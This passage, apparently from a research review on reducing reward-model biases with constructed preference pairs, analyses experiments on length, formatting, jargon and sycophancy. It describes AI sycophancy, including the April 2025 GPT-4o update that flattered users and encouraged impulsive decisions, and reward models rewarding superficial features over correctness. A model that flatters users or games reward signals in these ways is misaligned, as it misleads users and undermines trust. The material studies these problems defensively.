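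The responses are only approximately matched in length. Two responses count as equally long if they fall into the same one of five bins, and one bin runs from 98 to 204 tokens. A classifier checked whether each edit had kept or changed the content as intended and removed less than 1% of the edits. It was trained on these same edits, with the intended kind of edit as the label, so it was unlikely to catch mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made regularly.

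### Reversing a label without a new judgement

Kim and colleagues use the second kind of edit to find rankings that depend on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to A′, which should have A's content and B's length. If the model now prefers B to A′, the ranking has flipped. The method flags a pair when more than half of its edited versions cause a flip, and it flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). Kim and colleagues then add the flipped comparisons to the training data with B labeled as the winner, so the model learns to score B above A′.

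Nobody judges whether B is better than A′. The flip shows that length, or something else the edit changed, decided the original ranking, but not that B has better content. GPT-4o-mini may have cut something useful from A, or the reward model may have scored both responses wrongly. The method also discards the evidence of the original label, which favoured A.

The worked example from the earlier sections illustrates the risk. The raters there choose the response with better content in 80% of pairs. Take 100 pairs in which the chosen response, A, is so long that the reward model scores it higher regardless of content. Suppose also that the model identifies the better content 75% of the time once the lengths match, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. With matched lengths, the model ranks A lower in 20 of the 80 pairs where A has better content and in 15 of the 20 where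 it has worse content. Matching the lengths therefore flips the ranking in 35 pairs, and the reversed label is wrong in 20 of them.

If the model judges content correctly 95% of the time, only 4 of 23 reversed labels would be wrong. If it is 80% accurate, the same as the raters, half would be wrong. Reversing labels therefore makes sense only if the model judges content more accurately than the raters. Getting a second judgment on a sample of the reversed pairs would have tested this.

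The choice of model makes the problem worse. Kim and colleagues say the reversed rankings came from OpenLLaMA-3B, a general language model, and they describe no earlier training that taught it to score responses. Without such training, its rankings and the labels made by reversing them would contain little information about content.

### What the equal-length pairs changed

The final training set had 412,286 pairs, about half of each kind. Kim and colleagues used it to retrain an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. They also trained OpenLLaMA-3B itself on the new pairs alone. For comparison, they rebuilt ODIN, an earlier method in which the reward model has two outputs, one meant to absorb the effect of length.

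Length-controlled accuracy measures length bias using Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. It is the share of these pairs in which the reward model also scores the shorter response higher.

| Reward model | Length-controlled accuracy | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 48.6% | 29.3% |
| Same model, all weights retrained | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
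| Same model, retrained with LoRA | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Kim and colleagues report an overall RewardBench 2 score of 25.0% for the existing model, but the category scores they give for it average 29.3%. With the corrected figure, none of the retrained models beats the existing one.

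Full retraining removed the reward model's strong preference for longer responses, but the model scored only 49.3% on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. A model that ignored length and recognised quality should score well above 50% on these pairs. On RewardBench, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. All four categories ended within three points of 50%. Kim and colleagues describe this as more stable performance across categories and conclude that the method reduces length bias without harming general quality. The scores are equally consistent with the model having lost most of its other preferences along with its length bias.

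The theory in the earlier sections also gives a reason to doubt that the pairs themselves taught the model to ignore length. Moya and colleagues describe these data as similar to ties, but training never compares a response with a longer or shorter copy of itself. It compares the edited response A′ with B, which has the same length, and each original with a version that has different content but the same length. Length therefore roughly cancels out of every margin, and the pairs put no direct pressure on its weight. Length-controlled accuracy did not change with LoRA, which fits this prediction, though Kim and colleagues attribute that result to the limits of training only part of the model.

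Their chatbot results are more favourable. They trained chatbots from the same starting point with the scores of every reward model except the LoRA version, then compared the answers with those of LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The chatbot trained with the existing reward model won 28.5% of comparisons. Those trained with the two retrained reward models won 30.7% and 32.6%, with answers about half as long (an average of about 1,100 instead of 2,048). After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate was 19.0% with the existing reward model and about 36% or 37% with the retrained ones. The main text and the appendix differ on which retrained model produced which figures, but the two models' results are close.

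According to Kim and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-chat also judged these comparisons. In a repeat with Meta's newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the plain win rate rose only from 3.4% to 4.4%. Shorter answers that win slightly more often are still an improvement for users. It is unclear why the answers became shorter, because the starting chatbot wrote long ones and a reward model that ignored length would give it no reason to shorten them.

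### Wrong answers in good style

Pairs built to target a spurious feature can penalize it directly. For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response is wrong but well written. They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but it had trouble making them convincing. They had more success asking for answers with errors, which GPT-4 wrote in its usual polished style.

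For 3,062 of the pairs, GPT-4 changed the user's instruction into a similar one and answered that instead. This answer became the rejected response to the original instruction, while the chosen response came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specified fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. Park and colleagues then discarded the pairs that two existing judges both got right. This filter and their quality checks removed about 60% of the generated data.

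They used the pairs to retrain a reward model called FsfairX, mixing them with some of its original data and then merging the new weights with the old ones. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's hard chat category, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. That category includes adversarial examples made the same way, by changing the instruction, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar examples. Accuracy on reasoning also rose, from 86.4% to 90.6%, which is better evidence that the model learned something about errors from the pairs.

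Park and colleagues also wrote a small benchmark in which the wrong answer is tempting for a known reason. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, a gain of seven cases out of only 17. When it repeated familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, a loss of four cases out of only 12. These are counts of distinct cases; the benchmark includes each one twice with the responses swapped, which makes no difference to a model that scores responses one at a time.

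The dataset was not designed to target a single named feature. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses and several other models wrote the chosen ones, so a reward model could improve by learning to penalise GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they advise against training on it alone.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained model on formatting. For each format, they took 200 responses that used it and made versions without it, so that each pair differed only in that format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

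| Format | FsfairX chooses the formatted version | After training with OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The model moved towards 50% on four formats and away from it on lists and affirmative tone. One would expect this if nobody controlled how often each format appeared in the chosen and rejected responses. Reber and colleagues also found that the same model's improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared.

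### How few pairs can create a format bias

Zhang and colleagues also created format biases on purpose. They removed every pair with list formatting from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. The model chose lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7% (at most about 500 pairs). For bold text, the same share raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

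These pairs are constructed like ties, except that the formatted response always wins instead of winning half the time. Content cancels out of the margin, so the model can reduce its loss only by rewarding the format. The pairs made up less than 1% of the data, but no other examples counteracted them because the researchers had removed all other data about lists. In an ordinary dataset, where lists are common, a few hundred pairs would have to outweigh thousands of others.

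The test is also very sensitive, because when two responses differ only in formatting, even a tiny weight on formatting decides the winner. A win rate of 77.5% therefore does not mean the model would choose a wrong answer with a list over a correct answer without one.

Deleting biased data can reduce format bias without corrective pairs, but it can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing lists or bold text, the model became almost neutral, choosing bold text 49% of the time and lists 52.5%. But this removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat category fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A variant of ODIN's two-output design, trained on the full dataset, was about as neutral and scored 72.8%. It needed no constructed pairs, but it required a formula for counting formatting features, such as bold words.

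### Adding the bias to the rejected response

All four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on Skywork, a public dataset that includes OffsetBias. Those models still favoured padded responses much more often than people did, so including OffsetBias did not solve the problem. It may have narrowed the gap, but no comparison without it is available.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the four models on pairs aimed at one feature at a time. They selected Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and left the chosen response unchanged. The two responses still differ in content, but now the rejected one also has the extra padding, list or jargon.

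The sets were small, with 1,000 pairs for length, 1,000 for vagueness, and 750 each for structure and jargon. For structure and jargon, the researchers added 250 ordinary examples to keep the data reasonably close to normal conversations. They trained with LoRA for three passes over the data.

Average miscalibration across the study's five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average RewardBench scores barely changed. The table shows the results for four of the features, with changes in percentage points.

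| Feature | Skew before | Skew after | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | 89.5% | 79.5% | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The improvements on jargon and vagueness are too large to be sampling noise. On length, the models chose the padded version much less often after training, closer to the 33.7% rate at which people chose it, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely rose. Low agreement among the human judges on these pairs limits how far miscalibration could fall.

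Most of the improvement could come from a general penalty on length and jargon, without any better sense of when extra words or technical terms are useful. If a model's choices were unrelated to people's choices within the set of pairs, so that only the overall rates mattered, reducing its skew on length from 60.1% to 44.9% would lower miscalibration by 5.0 points, compared with the 3.4 observed. The fall in skew on jargon would lower it by 15.0 points, compared with the 17.1 observed. A general penalty works well for jargon because people rejected the version with more jargon in about four fifths of the pairs.

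### Correcting a preference that people share

Penalizing structure raised the models' miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%, although the confidence interval includes no change. The models had already chosen the structured response about as often as people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. Every pair aimed at structure still marked the response with the list as worse, and training pushed the models below the human rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues also attribute the rise to overcorrection.

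In the worked example, aimed pairs overcorrected only when there were more than enough to cancel the bias. No pairs were needed for structure, so any aimed pairs would overcorrect. Ties with random labels would also have risked overcorrecting, because they push the model towards choosing lists half the time, while people chose lists in about 90% of these pairs. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the model's skew with people's before building any pairs.

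A fixed label can also be wrong in individual pairs. GPT-4o might turn a muddled rejected response into a clear list that readers would prefer to the chosen one, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe no check for this. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same construction but keep a pair only if the chosen response is still better after the rewrite. They report that retraining on the filtered pairs made reward models more robust on tests of superficial features and largely preserved their general accuracy.

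Corrections for several features can be combined. Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness and trained on all 1,500. Skew fell to 45.2% on length, just over 23% on jargon and 38.5% on vagueness. The results for length and jargon were close to those from training on each feature separately, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

### The same rewriter in training and testing

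GPT-4o wrote both the rejected responses used for training and the pairs used for testing, following the same instructions for adding each feature. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning to recognise how GPT-4o adds jargon when given one particular instruction. It might still give high scores to jargon written by a human expert or a different chatbot.

The test does rule out one simpler shortcut, which is penalising GPT-4o's writing in general. A model could have learned to do this because only the rejected response in each training pair was a GPT-4o rewrite. Both responses in each test pair are GPT-4o rewrites, so a general penalty would mostly cancel out. A fairer test of the remaining possibility would use a different rewriter, or natural responses that people had matched for quality.

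The average RewardBench score shows that retraining did not badly damage the models, but many of the benchmark's pairs do not depend on jargon or padding. A reward model could keep its score and still penalise technical terms that a doctor needs to use.

### Minimal pairs against aimed pairs

None of these experiments compares a reward model trained on minimal pairs with one trained on aimed pairs made from the same responses. The closest comparison is between the two LoRA experiments, which used adapters of the same size. Kim and colleagues trained their model on more than 400,000 pairs in which the two responses were roughly equal in length, but it still agreed with people on only about a quarter of the pairs where the shorter response was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues' models chose the padded version 15 points less often after training on 1,000 pairs in which the worse response was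 padded.

The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiments also used different models, data and tests. Kim and colleagues' LoRA model barely changed on RewardBench either, so the training may have had little effect overall.

A controlled comparison would need to measure separately whether a model relies less on style and whether it judges content better. The three kinds of accuracy in RM-Bench allow this. Less reliance on style should raise accuracy when the worse response is more elaborate and lower it when the better response is more elaborate. Better judgement of content should raise accuracy when the styles match.

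Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report all three for a method that constructs no pairs. They estimate how each existing training pair affects a model's errors on RM-Bench, give some pairs more weight and others less, and retrain. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B and, again, the Skywork data.

| Which response is more elaborate | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
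| The better one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points when style was misleading, nearly equal to the 14.0-point drop when style was helpful. It changed little when styles matched. The new weights made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at recognising the right answer. The researchers intended this trade-off, choosing the weights to improve accuracy on the third row at the expense of the first.

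A more detailed target, which treated subjects such as code and chat separately, involved a smaller trade-off on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points where style was misleading and fell by 5.6 where it was helpful, and the overall score improved by 1.7 points. However, the same weights lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The RewardBench 2 results are the better guide to how these models would do on other data, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test.

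## Does it reduce reliance on sycophancy?

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs aimed at sycophancy, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The same method had worked well on jargon and vague claims. Sycophancy is harder to target because the word covers both a flattering tone, which an editor can remove without changing the answer, and agreement with a user's mistaken belief, which is part of the answer itself. Agreement is also only sometimes a fault, since a user who is right should be told so.

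### Three ways to build the pairs

The table shows three constructions, using the pasta example. The third needs two pairs.

| Construction | User's prompt | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, with and without flattery | Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains? | Water boils at a lower temperature there. | What a brilliant question! Water boils at a lower temperature there. |
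| True answer against agreeable answer | I think water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. Am I right? | No, it boils at a lower temperature. | Yes, it boils at a higher temperature. |
| Opposite opinions, first pair | I think water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. What happens there? | Water boils at a lower temperature. | Water boils at a higher temperature. |
| Opposite opinions, second pair | I think water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. What happens there? | Water boils at a lower temperature. | Water boils at a higher temperature. |

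In the first construction, the two responses tie. If a coin toss picks the winner, training lowers the weight on praise but does not directly affect the weight on agreement, because both responses say the same thing about boiling water. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can change how a reward model scores agreement relative to correction.

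The second construction makes that comparison, pairing a correct answer with one that agrees with the user's false belief. Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for a correct answer and *g* points for agreeing with the user. The margin between the two responses is then a − g, which training can increase by raising *a* or lowering *g*. If every training pair is of this kind, a model can rank them all correctly by preferring whichever response contradicts the user, and it would then penalise correct answers to users who are right. Editing the responses cannot solve this problem, because every correct answer to a prompt that states a false belief disagrees with the user.

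The third construction changes the prompt instead. Response A is correct under both prompts, but it contradicts the first user and agrees with the second, so the margins are *a* − *g* and *a* + *g*. With the weights from the worked example, *a* = 1.39 and *g* = 0.85, the first pair pushes *g* down by 0.37 and the second pushes it up by 0.10. The two pushes cancel when *g* is zero, so these pairs do not overcorrect as aimed pairs can. But they weaken as the model becomes more confident about the facts. If *a* were 4, the net push on *g* would fall from 0.27 to 0.03.

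Including users with opposite opinions is not enough, because the labels must also favour accurate responses. Shapira and colleagues note that raters may favour agreement with whatever the user believes. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue.

### How much do people reward agreement?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that people somewhat prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. It analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from these comparisons. With the other features held fixed, people were more likely to choose a response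 that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a response that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement because people wrote the corrections, while each agreeing response was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually preferred explained corrections,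 though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. It uses a language model to rate how much each response in three preference datasets agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is valid.

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less |
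|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma's pairs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, it was chosen about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response was chosen more often than it was rejected, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

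The Chatbot Arena figure fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not control for differences between the responses other than agreement.

Even appropriate agreement can cause problems in training. If most users who make a claim are right, the agreeing response will usually be correct, so a reward model that cannot check the claim may reward agreement instead of correctness, just as it may reward length instead of detail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility.

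Direct tests suggest that reward models score sycophantic responses higher on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the problem might not show up in an average over all of them.

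### The GPT-4o update

User approval contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The case also provides little evidence about preference pairs, because users gave these ratings to single responses.

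The failure also shows how standard tests can miss sycophancy. OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users.

### Retraining on agreeable responses

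For sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 training pairs, half the number they used for length or vagueness. In each pair, GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected response to agree more with the user. After retraining, the models chose the sycophantic response 7.9 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 22.8 points to a rise of 6.9. Miscalibration, or disagreement with the human majority, rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, with a confidence interval for the change from −11.0 to 18.7 points. The experiment therefore does not show whether the training helped or did harm.

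The change is still in the direction the earlier theory would predict. As with lists, the models had no excess preference to remove, because they already chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues again attribute the rise to overcorrection.

A general penalty on sycophancy could not have reduced miscalibration here. Suppose people choose the sycophantic response half the time, and the model chooses it at some rate *s*, unrelated to which pairs people choose it in. The expected disagreement is

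s × 0.5 + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 50%,

whatever the value of *s*. The only way to do better is to learn when people want agreement and when they do not. The training pairs contained little information about that, because the agreeable version always lost.

The human majority may also be the wrong target for sycophancy. Readers can see that padding wastes their time, so their dislike of it is a good reason to train against it. With sycophancy, the concern is that people approve of answers that are bad for them. A reward model that chose flattery less often than people do might be an improvement, but it would be scored as miscalibrated. The users who liked the GPT-4o update would have been a poor standard for the same reason.

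However, these pairs do not show that the human judges were wrong. The prompts expressed opinions on topics such as modern art, and the flattery was mild, so a warm reply may be harmless.

For factual questions, a better test would use prompts where the truth is known and report two results: how often the reward model prefers correction when the user is wrong, and how often it prefers agreement when the user is right. A model that had only learned to contradict users would do well on the first and badly on the second. When evaluating chatbots, Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly count agreement as a fault only when the claim calls for a challenge. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 examples, although the labellers had discussed their disagreements before finalizing their labels.

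### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

All three constructions assume that a model learns sycophancy from responses that flatter or agree. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can also learn sycophancy from pairs that contain no clear examples of it.

They studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data. To measure sycophancy, they asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, averaged over 11 challenges. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 12% before training on preference pairs with DPO to 32% afterwards.

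Very few training pairs resembled this situation. Only 4% involved more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. In those, the user typically asked the model to add facts it had missed, and both responses complied. Overall, chosen responses were no more agreeable than rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

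The difference came from which models had written the responses. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Reversing the labels is not a practical remedy, because it trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

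Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the DPO objective. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the scores that best fit the labels are

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R would write response *y*. A response scores highly if it is much more typical of C than of R. Training therefore makes the student more like C and less like R in general, which can include how readily it gives in to a user.

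Across 15 students trained on responses from different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This does not fully isolate sycophancy as the cause, because larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so a pair with a large gap in sycophancy would usually have a large gap in ability too.

Blank and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by how closely the difference in the model's internal activity between the two responses matched the change that DPO had caused on the sycophancy test. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. In a separate test, about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so deleting flattering phrases would leave most of it in place.

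In the other main part of the OLMo data, GPT-4.1 picked winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 models, and training on that part alone increased sycophancy less than half as much. Having one model write both responses in every pair would remove the difference between models, but edited responses can carry their own cues.

These experiments trained student language models directly on the pairs. A separate reward model would learn from the same labels, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learn to recognise the style of particular chatbots. Neither study tested whether such a reward model would also favour responses that give in to the user.

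### A planted phrase

Researchers can also plant a spurious feature in the training data, so that they know exactly how strongly it predicts the label. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on this data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses, so it no longer helped to identify the better one.

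A standard reward model scored 59.2% on the HH-RLHF test, compared with 70.6% when both its training and test data lacked the planted phrase. On four other datasets, its average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.9%.

The standard model relied heavily on the phrase. Its test accuracy was slightly lower than if it had judged by the phrase alone whenever only one response in a pair contained it. If the phrase was placed independently in each response, the response with the phrase was the chosen one in 94% of such training pairs, and 42% of test pairs had the phrase in only one response. A model that judged those test pairs by the phrase alone would get half of them right. With the standard model's usual 70.6% accuracy on the rest, it would score 62% overall.

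Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, lost much less accuracy, falling from 72.3% to 70.6% on HH-RLHF and from 62.3% to 61.2% on the other datasets. CausalRM divides the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. Training discourages the other part from containing information that predicts the preference, and requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The method uses no constructed pairs and does not require researchers to specify the phrase in advance. A rival method that did require this scored 67.1% on HH-RLHF.

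Yang and colleagues describe this as a test of sycophantic bias, but the planted phrase neither praises the user nor agrees with a claim. It is closer to a formatting feature, such as bold text. Training on pairs that differ only in the phrase and are labeled as ties would target it directly, and a developer who knew about the phrase could delete it. The results therefore show that CausalRM resists a fixed verbal cue, but they don't show that it detects when a user is wrong.

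### Varying the prompt

Other methods change the prompt, as in the third construction, to make the answer depend less on the user's opinion. For example, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on synthetic examples, made from public language tasks, that taught the models to give the correct answer regardless of the user's stated opinion. Sharma and colleagues list this method among the possible remedies for sycophancy.

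Consistency training does not need a correct answer. The version called bias-augmented consistency training has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any misleading cue and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as the user's opinion.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

A second version, activation consistency training, trains the model so that its internal activity on the altered question matches its activity on the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two versions. According to the summary in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), they reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but the first was better at preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules.

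Because the model supplies its own target answers, developers can generate fresh training data without asking anyone to judge the responses. But consistency training cannot correct a mistake the model also makes without the cue. If the model's answer without the cue is that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, training will teach it to give that answer to every user. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites later work in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

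These methods train the language model that writes the answers, but a similar rule could apply to a reward model. It would be a mistake to require a response to get the same score under both prompts, because the training loss leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt undetermined. The rule would have to compare margins instead. For two prompts x₁ and x₂ that state opposite opinions, and two responses A and B, it would require

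r(x₁, A) − r(x₁, B) = r(x₂, A) − r(x₂, B).

In the boiling-water example, this means a − g = a + g, which is true only if *g* is zero. A developer would still have to choose prompts where the user's statement should make no difference. If the user reports a thermometer reading rather than an opinion, a good answer may need to take the reading into account.

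## Can minimal pairs help when the spurious features are unknown?

A developer must know that the reward model rewards padding before building pairs aimed at padding. Some cues, such as which chatbot wrote a response, are hard to guess in advance. To build minimal pairs, the developer instead needs a list of the attributes that make a response good, such as accuracy and completeness. If an editor changes only those attributes, every other feature stays the same in both versions, including features no one has noticed.

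CROME, the method whose theorem about ideal edits came up earlier, is the main attempt to use minimal pairs in this way.

### How CROME builds its training data

Srivastava and colleagues start from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, and use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. The method has five steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini lists five qualities that a good response needs.
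2. It rewrites the chosen response to make it worse in one quality at a time, and the rejected response to make it better in one quality at a time.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended quality and nothing else.
4. The researchers make ties by attaching two responses to an unrelated question that neither of them answers.
5. They keep the constructed pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

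The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original. The edits cost about $120, while the computing time to train one of the reward models cost about $300.

The edits are not always minimal. For a prompt that asks for a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. To make the chosen response less clear, it deletes an example about forests and the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. This also makes the response shorter and less complete, yet the edit passed the check. A list of good qualities can also bring in a spurious feature under another name. The edit for conciseness pads the chosen response and labels the padded version as worse, which makes a pair aimed against length.

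The unrelated questions are meant to correct for such accidents. Suppose two responses differ in content and length. When they are paired with an unrelated question, neither response's content is useful. If the reward model gives neither response credit for its content, only length can make their rewards differ, and the pair works like any other tie.

But a reward model could also satisfy these ties by giving every irrelevant response the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant ones. This is consistent with Srivastava and colleagues' claim that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the answer is relevant.

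The filter in the last step may matter as much as the edits. It drops a minimal pair if the ordinary reward model already gives the better response more than an 80% chance of winning. In the worked example, the model's weights are 1.39 for content and 0.85 for length. If an edit makes the content one unit worse and the response one unit shorter, the model gives the better response a 90% chance and the filter drops the pair. If the edit makes the response one unit longer instead, the chance is only 63% and the pair stays. The filter therefore favors pairs in which the worse response is longer, even though nobody specified length as a spurious feature. The same would happen with any other feature that the ordinary model relies on and the edits sometimes change.

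The filter keeps ties where the ordinary model gives one response more than a 70% chance of being preferred, much like selection by margin in *Selective Tie Learning*. Like that method, it is also more likely to keep mislabelled pairs, which here include failed edits that the check missed.

### Results on RewardBench and reWordBench

Most of the experiments use Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT as a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each one separately. Srivastava and colleagues compare CROME with a baseline trained on UltraFeedback alone and with RRM, an earlier method that makes extra pairs without editing any text. The table gives RewardBench scores averaged over three training runs, and Chat-Hard is the benchmark's hard chat category.

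| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, baseline | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise, CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, baseline | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
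| Separate scores, CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

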